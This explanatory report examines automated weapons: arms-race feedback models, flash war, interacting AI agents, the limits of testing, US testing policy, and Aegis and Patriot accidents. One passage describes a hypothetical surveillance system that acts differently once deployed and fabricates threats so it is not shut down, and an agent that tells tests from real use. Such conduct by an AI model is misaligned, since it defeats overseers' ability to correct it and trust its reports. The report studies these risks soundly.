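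Smith reports limited evidence that stable equations like Richardson's describe governments' military spending. The equations fitted India and Pakistan better than most between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern then seems to have broken down. Richardson said that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". A program with a fixed rule for responding cannot stop to think, so the equations may describe automated forces better than they describe governments.

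Richardson's countries react immediately. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, examine a version in which they react to arms levels from some time ago. Even if *ab* is greater than *kl*, the balance is then stable only if the delay is shorter than

*π ÷ (4D) × [(a + b) − √((a + b)² − 4D)]*, where *D = ab − kl*

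In the example with reactions of 0.8 and time measured in years, the limit is about ten and a half months. With a longer delay, the countries keep correcting for outdated arms levels, and the swings widen as they did with the slow radiator. A slower loop is therefore not always safer. The limit shrinks as the reactions get stronger, so the danger lies in doing a lot before seeing the results.

### Ten responses at two speeds

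Armed forces often exchange separate actions rather than adjusting continuously. Suppose each response is 0.8 times as large as the action before it. The tenth response is then about 0.11 times the size of the first action (0.8^10). If each response is instead 1.2 times as large, the tenth is about 6.2 times the size of the first action (1.2^10). Even the shrinking exchange does some damage, since the first action and all the responses to it add up to five times the size of the first action.

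The gain depends on how both sides respond. If one side answers every action with 0.9 times the force and the other with 1.3 times, each full round multiplies the force by 1.17. The exchange escalates even though the first side, like profnath's program, always responds with less than it received.

Ten responses that take six hours each last two and a half days, which gives commanders time to discuss each one, contact the other side, perhaps learn that the first shot was an accident, and decide to respond less strongly or not at all. At one second each, all ten are over in ten seconds. A supervisor who needs half a minute to understand the situation would be 30 responses behind. If each response is 1.2 times the size of the one before, the latest would by then be about 237 times the size of the first action.

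Speed can matter even when people make every decision. SIPRI (2025) warns that if decision-support systems push leaders to react faster, miscalculations and errors may become more likely, including in decisions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

### The flash war argument

A flash war would be a rapid escalation caused by automated forces reacting to one another before people can intervene. Scharre argues that the risk should be taken seriously. Forces that wait for human approval may lose to forces that do not, so each side has a reason to automate if it expects the other to. Both sides keep their software secret, so neither can test how the two systems will interact. An accident or a minor clash could then set off a series of reactions that neither government chose, and no outside authority could halt both sides the way an exchange operator can halt trading.

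Vignard's 2017 UNIDIR paper, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, makes a similar argument about a "flash conflict". She points out that each algorithm in a flash crash follows its own correct logic, so the crash is not an error as such. An adversary might also start a flash conflict deliberately, by using a cyber operation to provoke the other side's systems.

Automated systems could react to one another in unexpected ways even within one military. Different suppliers build its systems for different purposes, and testing every combination is difficult and expensive. Using the same code everywhere would make the systems more compatible, but they would then share its flaws.

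Operators may not recognize a feedback loop between automated systems while it is running. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) attributes this to complexity combined with tight coupling, in which parts are linked with so little slack that a change in one immediately affects another. Operators can only infer such loops from their effects, and may not think to do so if the loop lies outside their understanding of how the system works. The paper also lists flash war as a possible cause of failure, based on a meeting of experts rather than on incidents.

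### Swarms and interacting AI agents

Interactions between machines can also be useful. They can produce emergent behaviour, which arises from the interactions between a system's parts and is hard to predict from the parts alone. Suppose 20 drones search a valley, and each flies to the nearest area that no other drone is covering. If the enemy shoots one down, its neighbours fill the gap. An operator cannot predict where a particular drone will be in ten minutes, but can be fairly confident that the swarm will cover the valley.

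Daniel Trusilo argues in the Lieber Institute's *Implications of Emergent Behavior for Ethical AI Principles for Defense* that individual drones may become less predictable while the swarm becomes more reliable. An assessment therefore has to specify whether it is about the drones or the swarm. His argument is conceptual and not based on trials. It also applies better to searches than to attacks, where a civilian's safety depends on what one particular drone does, even if the commander cares only whether the swarm completes its mission.

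Automated systems can cause trouble when many of them respond to the same signal. Chiodo and Müller imagine electricity companies that each program customers' devices to switch on when demand is lowest. If every company chooses 2 a.m., demand jumps and the grid may fail. A drone swarm would have a similar problem if all its drones turned towards the same decoy.

Chiodo and Müller call such cases algorithmic collisions. They note that the number of possible interactions grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, so 10 systems form 45 pairs and 20 form 190. Developers often do not know which other algorithms theirs will meet. Chiodo and Müller think military escalation is less obscure in this respect, because the states involved at least know of each other. But an army may still know very little about its enemy's software.

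Newer systems may be even harder to predict. AI agents are programs that plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Most current agents use language models, which can respond differently to the same input. In a 2025 essay for SIPRI, Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine two states that use such agents for cyber attack and defence. The attacking agent learns that more aggressive attacks get it further into a network, and the defending agent learns that striking back protects the network better than blocking. Without human oversight, each agent could make the other more aggressive.

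The bookselling programs had fixed multipliers, but in this example learning raises the gain, so developers could measure a safe gain in a trial and find a higher one later. The SIPRI essay adds that most safety evaluations take place inside a single AI laboratory, and that no framework requires or enables laboratories to test how their agents behave together. Agents already interact in large numbers. According to the Carnegie Endowment, a social network called Moltbook opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, though people could watch.

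### How far does the comparison with markets hold?

All E-mini trading takes place on one electronic exchange, where programs can send and cancel orders very quickly. Weapons, by contrast, take time to reach their targets. A drone flying at 50 metres a second needs 33 minutes to cover 100 kilometres, and automation does not shorten the flight. Automating a decision that took people six hours cuts the total response time from about six and a half hours to half an hour, but automating one that took five minutes saves at most five minutes.

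However, an opponent can respond before the drone arrives. Radar signals travel at the speed of light, so software could detect a launch and react within seconds. Alerts and launches can therefore trigger one another much faster than the two sides can exchange hits.

Range limits how far a clash can spread, and ammunition limits how long it can grow. Suppose each side has 100 missiles, the first side fires one, and each volley is 1.2 times the last. The second side runs out during its tenth volley, by which time the first has fired about 85, so the growth stops only after they have fired about 185 of their 200 missiles. This takes 19 seconds if the volleys are one second apart, but nine and a half hours if they are half an hour apart, which is long enough for either government to call a halt.

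Cyber operations most resemble market conditions, because code arrives almost instantly and is easy to copy. In a 2016 contest run by DARPA, a US military research agency, programs had to find and repair flaws in their own software within seconds while looking for flaws in their opponents'. Vignard also recounts Edward Snowden's allegation that MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency programme, could include automatic counterstrikes against the source of an attack. Snowden warned that an error in it could start an accidental war. Yet cyber weapons can also run out, in a sense, because code that exploits an unknown flaw loses its value once the other side discovers the flaw.

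Electronic warfare can be just as fast. A radar can repeatedly change frequency to escape jamming, and the jammer can follow it each time. The immediate result is a lost signal rather than casualties, so the greater danger is that a person or another system treats the sudden loss of a radar as the start of an attack.

The case for automation is strongest in missile defence, because an incoming missile may leave only minutes or seconds to respond. Shooting it down removes a threat without creating a new one for the attacker, so it tends to limit escalation. Escalation would require another step, such as an automatic strike on the launcher or an opponent's warning system misidentifying the interceptor as an attack.

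Vignard, the SIPRI essay, and Chiodo and Müller document no case of opposing automated forces escalating a conflict by themselves. Vignard's examples of runaway interaction come from share trading and bookselling, SIPRI's cyber spiral is hypothetical, and Chiodo and Müller illustrate military escalation with a fictional film. Secrecy could hide real cases, as with the data loops. UNIDIR wrote in 2016 that few if any deployed weapons were autonomous in a general way, so two such weapons had had little opportunity to interact. Researchers have instead studied escalation through wargames and simulations.

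## Why can testing not settle how a system will behave in war?

Thorough testing finds many faults before armed forces field a weapon, but the results apply to war only as far as the tests resemble it. An enemy has good reason to create conditions that the tests did not cover. Even without an enemy, a system that passed its tests can fail because it meets unfamiliar conditions, because it has learned to rely on the wrong clues, or because two things interact that nobody thought to test together.

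### How a system can pass its tests and fail in use

Developers of learned software usually set aside part of their data before training and measure the finished model's accuracy on that part. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, point out that this accuracy carries over to new data only if the new data resemble the training data. When they don't, the model still produces an answer, which may be confident but wrong.

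*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) gives new military uniforms as one cause of such a distribution shift. The test images would not expose this problem because they come from the same collection as the training images and show the old uniforms.

Training a system on varied data may not prepare it for places where it was never tested. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) imagine a weapon trained on many kinds of landscape but field-tested only in temperate parts of Europe. Each time the developers adjust it to do better in the trials, they fit it more closely to European conditions. It may then do worse in the tropics, even though its training data included them.

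A shift can also change how often things occur rather than what they look like. The US Army sent Patriot air-defence batteries to Iraq in 2003 expecting heavy missile attacks. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, there were nine ballistic missile attacks that the batteries might have had to counter in the first 30 days of combat, and 41,000 aircraft sorties. An official task force put the ratio of friendly to enemy objects at 4,000 to one. Suppose a system mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. If missiles and friendly aircraft are equally common, almost every alarm is correct. At 4,000 to one, there are four false alarms for every missile, even though the system's error rate is the same.

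Networks can also learn to rely on irrelevant features of an image. If most of the training photographs of tanks show woodland and most of those of trucks show open roads, a network can score well by detecting trees. Test photographs with the same pattern will not reveal the problem, and the network may then fail to recognize a tank on a road. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found a real case in medicine when they trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. About 34% of the images from one hospital system showed pneumonia, but only about 1% of those from another, and a network could identify which of the two an image came from more than 99.9% of the time. A network could therefore use an image's source to help predict pneumonia. A network trained on images from both systems did well on other images from them and clearly worse on images from a third.

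Enemies can exploit such weaknesses. Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a trial in which DARPA engineers spent six days improving a system for detecting people while US Marines walked around in front of it. On the seventh day, they put it in the middle of a traffic circle, and eight Marines tried to approach from a distance and touch it without being detected. All succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed up as a fir tree. A human sentry would have noticed a cardboard box crossing the road, but the system had only learned to detect people who were walking.

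The Marines fooled the system without access to its software, by doing something that was missing from its training data. A real enemy would have more time to experiment and a stronger motive. Scharre calls tricks that exploit a system's predictable behaviour "behavioral hacking", and they are possible because the same predictability that helps people supervise a system also makes it easier to fool.

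The F-22s' computers failed at the international date line although the aircraft faced no opponent and had no learned software. Scharre cites Don Sheppard, a retired Air Force general, who said on CNN in 2007 that the pilots could not reset their systems and had to follow their tanker aircraft back to Hawaii. The F-22's testers all knew that the date line existed but, as Scharre points out, had missed how it would interact with the software. Such failures are hard to test for because each part may work properly until a particular condition arises, and the testers would have to think of that condition first.

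### How many clean trials are enough?

Even if a test resembles war perfectly, it takes a great many trials to show that failures are rare. Suppose a system fails in a fraction *p* of its uses. The chance that *n* independent trials produce no failure at all is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance drops to 5%. If the true rate were higher, the trials would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Solving for *p* gives a simple rule:

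*upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 50 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be 6%, and after 300 it could still be 1%. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 ÷ *n*, and they need about 47,000 trials.

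To be likely to pass, the system also has to fail considerably less often than the rate its developers want to demonstrate. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 trials without a failure. Even one that fails once in 100,000 uses has about a one in four chance of failing at least once.

The more often a system makes decisions, the lower its failure rate needs to be. Stadelmann and his co-authors describe software that inspects an object by classifying up to 30 images of it. If the software is 95% accurate per image, the chance of at least one mistake across 30 images is 1 − 0.95^30, or 78.5%. Similarly, a weapon with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 uses.

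The number of possible combinations of conditions is another obstacle. Suppose twenty yes-or-no conditions might affect a system, such as whether it is raining, whether the satellite signal is jammed and whether friendly troops are nearby. These can combine in 2^20 = 1,048,576 ways. At one trial a minute, day and night, testing each combination once would take about two years.

Testers can reduce the work by covering combinations of only a few conditions at a time. Eight well-chosen trials can include every combination of settings for every pair of the twenty conditions. These trials will expose a fault that occurs whenever it rains while the satellite signal is jammed, but they may miss one that requires rain, jamming and friendly troops together. They will also miss any fault that depends on a condition that isn't on the list. The full million trials would not have found the F-22's fault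 if nobody had listed the date line.

A single trial of each condition is also weak evidence if the system does not always respond the same way. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 AI models 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a question counted as passed only if the model answered it correctly in repeated tries and in slightly altered versions. Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the errors, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with errors about text.

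Small changes to an input can also cause a system to fail. Stadelmann and colleagues describe a language model's answer to an altered version of a well-known riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy. The altered version said the surgeon was the boy's father, but the model answered that the surgeon was his mother, which is the solution to the usual version. A test that used only the usual version would have missed this error.

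### What if the trials do not resemble the war?

The 3 ÷ *n* rule assumes that the trials are a random sample of the conditions in which people will use the system. If some uses are unlike any of the trials, the failure rate has two parts:

*overall failure rate = (1 − s) × p + s × q*

Here *s* is the share of uses unlike the trials, *q* is the failure rate in those uses, and *p* is the failure rate in the rest. After 30,000 clean trials, *p* is probably below 0.01%, but the trials provide no information about *q*. Suppose *s* is 1% and the system fails in all those cases, as it did with the Marines. The overall failure rate may then be as high as 1.01%, about a hundred times the bound the testers calculated. Running 30 million trials instead of 30,000 would lower that figure only to 1.00%.

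*s* can grow in a setting that reacts to the system. Once an enemy discovers that a cardboard box works against the system, many soldiers will carry one. If they use the boxes half the time, the failure rate rises to about 50%, although the software and its test record are unchanged. A test before deployment takes place before anyone has responded to the system, and the system's first use may begin to change the conditions under which it was tested.

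Interactions between machines pose a similar problem. If profnath had tested its bookselling program against competitors with fixed prices, the program would have undercut them correctly every time. Only a test with bordeebook's program, or one like it, would have revealed the price spiral.

The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose a drone records video on 30 flights, and developers test the recognition software on 1,000 frames from each. If the software classifies all 30,000 frames correctly, the failure rate may appear to be below 1 in 10,000. But frames from one flight share the same weather, terrain and vehicles. If the software is either right or wrong for a whole flight, the test amounts to 30 trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10%.

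### What can simulation, proofs and monitoring add?

A simulator can run 30,000 engagements overnight, including some that would be too rare or dangerous to stage. It can also set the system against a program that searches for ways to defeat it. But the simulator contains only what its builders put in. If the program can change only a simulated soldier's speed and route, it may find a good route, but it can't discover a tactic like hiding under a cardboard box.

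Engineers testing how a system would interact with an enemy's automated forces don't have the enemy's software, because it is secret, but they can simulate a range of possible responses. Suppose their own system answers every action with 0.9 times the force. The exchange dies out if the enemy's system answers with less than about 1.11 times the force, and escalates if it answers with more. The engineers then know which responses would be dangerous and how much room for error they have, but they still don't know what the enemy will do.

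Formal verification proves mathematically that software meets a written requirement for every input in a stated range, rather than testing a sample of inputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) did this in *Reluplex* for several requirements of a prototype system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. The system consisted of 45 neural networks, each with five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. An image classifier can have many thousands of inputs and millions of internal numbers, which makes it much harder to prove that it meets a requirement.

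Even with more computing power, engineers could not prove that a system will always recognise tanks correctly, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are tanks. Researchers can prove narrower statements, for example that slightly brightening a certain photograph will not change the label the system gives it. A proof also depends on assumptions about the outside world. Suppose engineers prove that a drone never attacks when its reported position lies outside a permitted area. If an enemy sends false navigation signals, the drone's reported position may be inside the area while it attacks a village outside it, even though the software works as proved.

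Proofs are still valuable when others react to the system, because some requirements do not depend on how anyone else behaves. For example, engineers might prove that the software never orders more than two launches without a new approval. The proof would not show that the first two launches are correct, but no trick or unexpected response could make the software order a third without approval, provided that the hardware works and the enemy cannot alter the software or fake an approval.

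Field trials use real sensors, weather and soldiers, so they can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate. The DARPA trial exposed a serious weakness in one day because the Marines could try whatever they liked. But field trials are slow and expensive, so testers seldom run enough of them to rule out rare failures. Soldiers who play the enemy may not think like the enemy, and they stop when the exercise ends.

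The advantage of monitoring a system in operation is that the conditions are real. Software can compare incoming images with the training data and warn the operator when an image looks unfamiliar. Stadelmann and his co-authors say that such methods often need a lot of computing power, are missing from many commercial systems and do not prevent all confident errors. People can also count failures, but this takes time. If a system's failure rate rises from 1% to 5% and its unit uses it 20 times a week, there is a 36% chance that the first week passes without a failure. Counting also requires somebody to check each target afterwards.

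After every update, old test results may no longer apply. Developers usually rerun earlier tests to check that a change has not broken something that used to work. This is worth doing, but those tests are not designed to find new faults, and a military that updates its software every week cannot repeat 30,000 field trials each time. Repeated testing can also mislead. Suppose a system that fails too often has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If its developers submit 14 slightly different versions that are no better, the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. The developers therefore need to run new tests on the final version and report the versions that failed.

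Colijn and Podar also raise the possibility that a system behaves well under supervision and differently in use. Their example is a surveillance system that, once deployed, reports false threats so that nobody shuts it down for underperforming. This scenario is hypothetical and would require software far more sophisticated than an image classifier. The possibility matters more for AI agents that can plan, because an agent that can tell a test from real use could pass any number of realistic trials and still behave differently in use.

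### Can testing settle narrow tasks?

Testing works much better for a narrow task in a bounded setting, such as a ship's gun that fires at fast objects on a collision course. If the gun's performance depends mainly on five quantities, such as the object's speed, height and direction, testing ten values of each gives 100,000 combinations. A simulator can run all of them, and engineers can check the simulator against a smaller number of live firings. Physics also limits what an enemy can do. A missile could fly too slowly to trigger the gun, but the ship would then have more time to respond in other ways.

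Scharre accepts that the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons may be manageable, but only in limited, controlled contexts. He thinks militaries could probably use some lawfully against military vehicles or under the sea, where no civilians are present, with strict limits on time and area. Small programs are also easier to get right. He notes that NASA eliminated errors in the space shuttle's software, but this took teams of engineers and a very laborious process for about 500,000 lines of code. He considers this unworkable for systems with many millions of lines.

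Simmons-Edler and colleagues make a similar distinction. They describe older weapons such as the Harpy as predictable because their tracking functions are simple, and they want additional oversight for weapons that need modern AI to work. Colijn and Podar's conclusion that people cannot reliably control autonomous weapons is therefore too broad. Most of their reasons concern learned or adaptive software and do not apply well to a seeker with a fixed list of radar signals.

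In the formula above, a bounded setting is one in which *s*, the share of unfamiliar uses, stays small, but it will stay small in war only if the bounds hold. An enemy can change a bound that depends on how people are expected to behave more easily than one that depends on physics or geography. The Patriot's task was fairly narrow, yet the expectation of heavy missile attack turned out to be wrong, and crews shot down friendly aircraft. Even for the Harpy, tests can show that it dives on radars with the right signal, but not that the enemy won't put such a radar beside a hospital.

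### What do US policy and legal reviews require?

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, is the main US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It requires realistic tests to ensure that the weapons work as expected against adversaries who adapt and use practicable countermeasures. A weapon must also keep its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. When developers change the software, they must check that its safety features still work and test any new ways it can operate. The directive also sets a standard of appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

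Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapon System directive* reports that senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment, unless the weapons qualify for an exemption. A reviewer can reject a weapon if its tests look too easy. But neither the testers nor the reviewer can account for a countermeasure that no one has thought of, so they can meet the requirement for adaptive adversaries only in part.

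The directive is under revision. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon on 5 June 2026 to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that. The stated reason for annual reviews is that AI capabilities are changing quickly. But the memorandum also calls for the Pentagon to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing. Tan still described the update as pending in late July, and the 90 days ended on 3 September.

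International law also creates a need for testing. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but it also reviews the legality of weapons.

William Boothby, a former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, argues in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that reviewers need tests that reproduce the type, sources and quantity of data an AI system will receive, as well as the tasks it will perform. Testers must also determine whether the system reliably warns its operator when it is not working as designed. For this they need a complete list of possible causes, including bias, hacking, corrupted software and deception by the AI itself. Such a list is hard to produce, since the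 F-22's testers could not identify every relevant cause even for a conventional aircraft.

Boothby also asks whether good test results are enough when nobody can explain how a system reaches its answers, because it may be right for the wrong reasons. He does not rule such systems out, but expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree. He suggests that they set minimum levels for different uses, with the highest for decisions such as whether to use nuclear weapons. He also notes that humans make mistakes, although theirs are usually easier to identify and learn from.

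A legal review normally covers only the circumstances in which a state intends to use a weapon, and Boothby says that a change in those circumstances calls for new legal advice. This works well if commanders decide on the change, for example by sending a weapon reviewed for desert use to a city. But if an enemy changes the circumstances, the state's intentions remain the same and there may be no obvious moment to ask for another review.

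### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

Testing can reduce uncertainty only if someone has the time, expertise and independence to do it properly. In the United States, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress established in 1983, oversees tests of major weapons under realistic conditions. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* explains that operational testing examines whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specifications. An autonomous weapon could meet a specification for detecting people who are walking and still fail an operational test in which people hide under cardboard boxes.

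In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed weapons delivery, and he expected the change to save $300 million a year. Former senior defence officials told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the cut could speed up fielding but might remove critical independent oversight (*Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*).

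*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a later report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, finds that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the testing office's capacity to oversee tests. Staff told the auditors that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They also lost access to some test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) adds that gaps in expertise emerged in electronic warfare, which involves jamming and false signals.

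The office has since regained some staff. A GAO table shows 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense gives a higher starting figure of 126 positions, of which 106 were filled. The office's oversight list shrank from 265 weapons programmes in 2024 to 173 in 2025. The cuts may not account for the whole drop, since the reasons for removing programmes included cancellations, mergers and decisions that oversight was no longer necessary.

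Some weapons may avoid this scrutiny. Staff told GAO that the armed services could use a fast track for prototypes and rapid fielding to skip certain operational tests. In February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 projects on that track, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), which Representative Donald Norcross also signed.

The results have also become harder for outsiders to see. By 31 July 2026 the office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its public website, the letter says. The Pentagon said the removal was meant to strengthen operational security. A published weakness can help an enemy devise a countermeasure, but these reports had already been public. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) found that the links were gone but the files were still on the site on 17 August, and it published copies.

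Congress has tried to protect the office. The defence act for 2026 requires the defence secretary to request enough money for it to carry out its duties, but Warren and Norcross argue, based on GAO's findings, that the department is not fully meeting this requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill still pending in December 2026, has sections on the office's deputy directors, public access to its annual reports and a repository for test data.

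## What do accidents with automated weapons show?

Accidents in combat can reveal faults that tests missed, and investigators sometimes publish what they find. The best-documented cases involve two American air-defence systems, Aegis and Patriot. Aegis links a warship's radar, displays and weapons, and Patriot does a similar job on land. Both are older than modern machine learning, but their crews already had to supervise fast software in battle.

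### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield used by both airliners and fighters. The ship shot the plane down within minutes, killing all 290 people on board.

Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior American officer, reviewed the sequence of events in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). Soon after the airliner took off, an operator picked up a transponder signal of a kind that Iranian F-14 fighters used. The airliner was not sending it. The operator had aimed the query at the airfield, and the equipment did not follow the airliner as it flew away, so the signal may have come from another aircraft. The crew labelled the airliner an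 F-14. It flew towards the ship and did not answer repeated radio challenges. When it was 12 to 15 nautical miles away, a crew member began to report that it was descending, as an attacker might. It was climbing, and the ship's sensors showed this. Between 20 and 30 seconds after the first of these reports, the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire.

Crowe concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that neither error was likely to have changed the outcome. Rogers had less than five minutes to decide, and would have had to treat any unidentified aircraft on that course as a possible attacker. Crowe placed the main responsibility on Iran, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that no American sailor would face discipline. But Crowe recommended considering a display that would show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending.

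An engineer had asked for such an indicator more than a decade earlier. For *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, Ding (2024) interviewed Matt Jaffe of RCA, which built Aegis. Jaffe had wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, but his managers did not adopt the idea. Operators therefore had to compare readings from different moments in their heads or on paper during a battle.

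The software may also have given the crew another aircraft's altitude. Vincennes had labelled the airliner track 4474, while a nearby American ship had labelled it 4131. Aegis appears to have merged the two records under 4131 and then reused 4474 for a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have seen it falling. Dotterway reconstructed this sequence in *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, and found that the data supported it. A simpler possibility is that somebody mistook the airliner's shrinking distance for a shrinking altitude.

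This was a misreading, not an amplifying feedback loop, because the airliner did not change course in response to anything the ship did. Dotterway argues that the main problem was a lack of negative (damping) feedback. Once the crew had confused two aircraft, nothing in the system drew their attention to the mistake.

### The missed Scud at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot system there failed to intercept it because of a timing error that grew the longer its computer ran.

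The computer counted time in tenths of a second, and binary arithmetic cannot represent a tenth exactly. Rounding lost about a ten-millionth of a second at each count. After 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, the error came to about a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the system searched for the missile in the wrong place. Ding reports that specialists knew about the fault and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

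The error grew by the same amount every hour, so it was not a feedback loop. A restart would have cleared it. Nobody made a bad decision to fire, so requiring a person to approve each shot would not have helped.

### The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003

Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which a person must authorize each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless a person stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly and are more likely to be misidentified. Hawley, an army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of such systems, had warned in 1992 against relying on the automatic mode. But after the Gulf War, the Army cut operators' training and used less experienced crews.

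On 23 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado and killed both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and its operators had about a minute to decide. According to Ding, testers had seen this kind of mistake before, but nobody had corrected it or included it in operators' training.

Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before anything fired, but left the units in automatic mode. In early April, radar interference made a nonexistent ballistic missile appear on the screens. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only that crews should prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at once. An interceptor launched and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot.

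*AI and Autonomy in War* (Lewis, 2018), a paper for the research organization CNA, gives a different account of the last step, in which the system recommended the target and an operator approved it despite evidence that it was not a missile. If Lewis is right, preventing the accident required the operator to question the system more, but if Hawley is right, nobody intended to fire, and the officer needed to know which mode the units were in.

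Both shoot-downs began with misidentifications, but other machines and people also reacted to the Patriot system. The false missile could appear when Patriot radars were close together and tracking the same aircraft, because their pulses interfered with each other. No account suggests that the false track then changed what the radars transmitted, which would have completed a loop. A fuller exchange took place between the two shoot-downs, when a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the pilot destroyed the Patriot battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The system's output had provoked a response that changed its surroundings, but the exchange ended there because the battery had been destroyed.

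The standby rule was a response to the first accident. It was meant to add a check, but it also gave an order to prepare the same effect as an order to fire.

### The Gettysburg and its own side's jets

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two people in the first jet ejected before the missile reached it. The Associated Press (2024) reported that both survived, one with minor injuries. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

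American aircraft had attacked the Houthis in Yemen hours earlier, and the Houthis had replied with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the ship's crew expected. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the ship's equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had failed repeatedly, and the sailors on watch did not know it was down. The datalink that shares aircraft positions was also unreliable. The crew believed every friendly aircraft had landed, and mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles.

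The launches were about a minute apart. The ship also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. Somebody radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the officer on watch for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). Even an order after two minutes would have come too late for the second jet, which escaped only because the missile missed.

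*Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025) attributes the accident to too little joint training, poor cohesion in the strike group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning sailors speaking up when they see a mistake. The cruiser had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that investigators also found that the crew relied too much on the ship's technology, but that they blamed the captain most.

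The captain could have asked more questions, but he was also working with equipment that the Navy had not yet fixed. Navy officials told reporters that the software problem behind the identification failures was not confined to cruisers, and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the accident.

The enemy's reaction added to the confusion. The early Houthi attack led commanders to reassign strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain. But the misidentification did not lead to a bigger one, so this too was a misreading in changed conditions rather than an amplifying loop.

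### Are such accidents inevitable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that operators do not foresee. Tight coupling leaves no time to work out what is happening before the effects spread. Perrow also argued that such systems place contradictory demands on their managers, because complexity calls for people on the spot who can improvise, while tight coupling calls for central control and immediate obedience.

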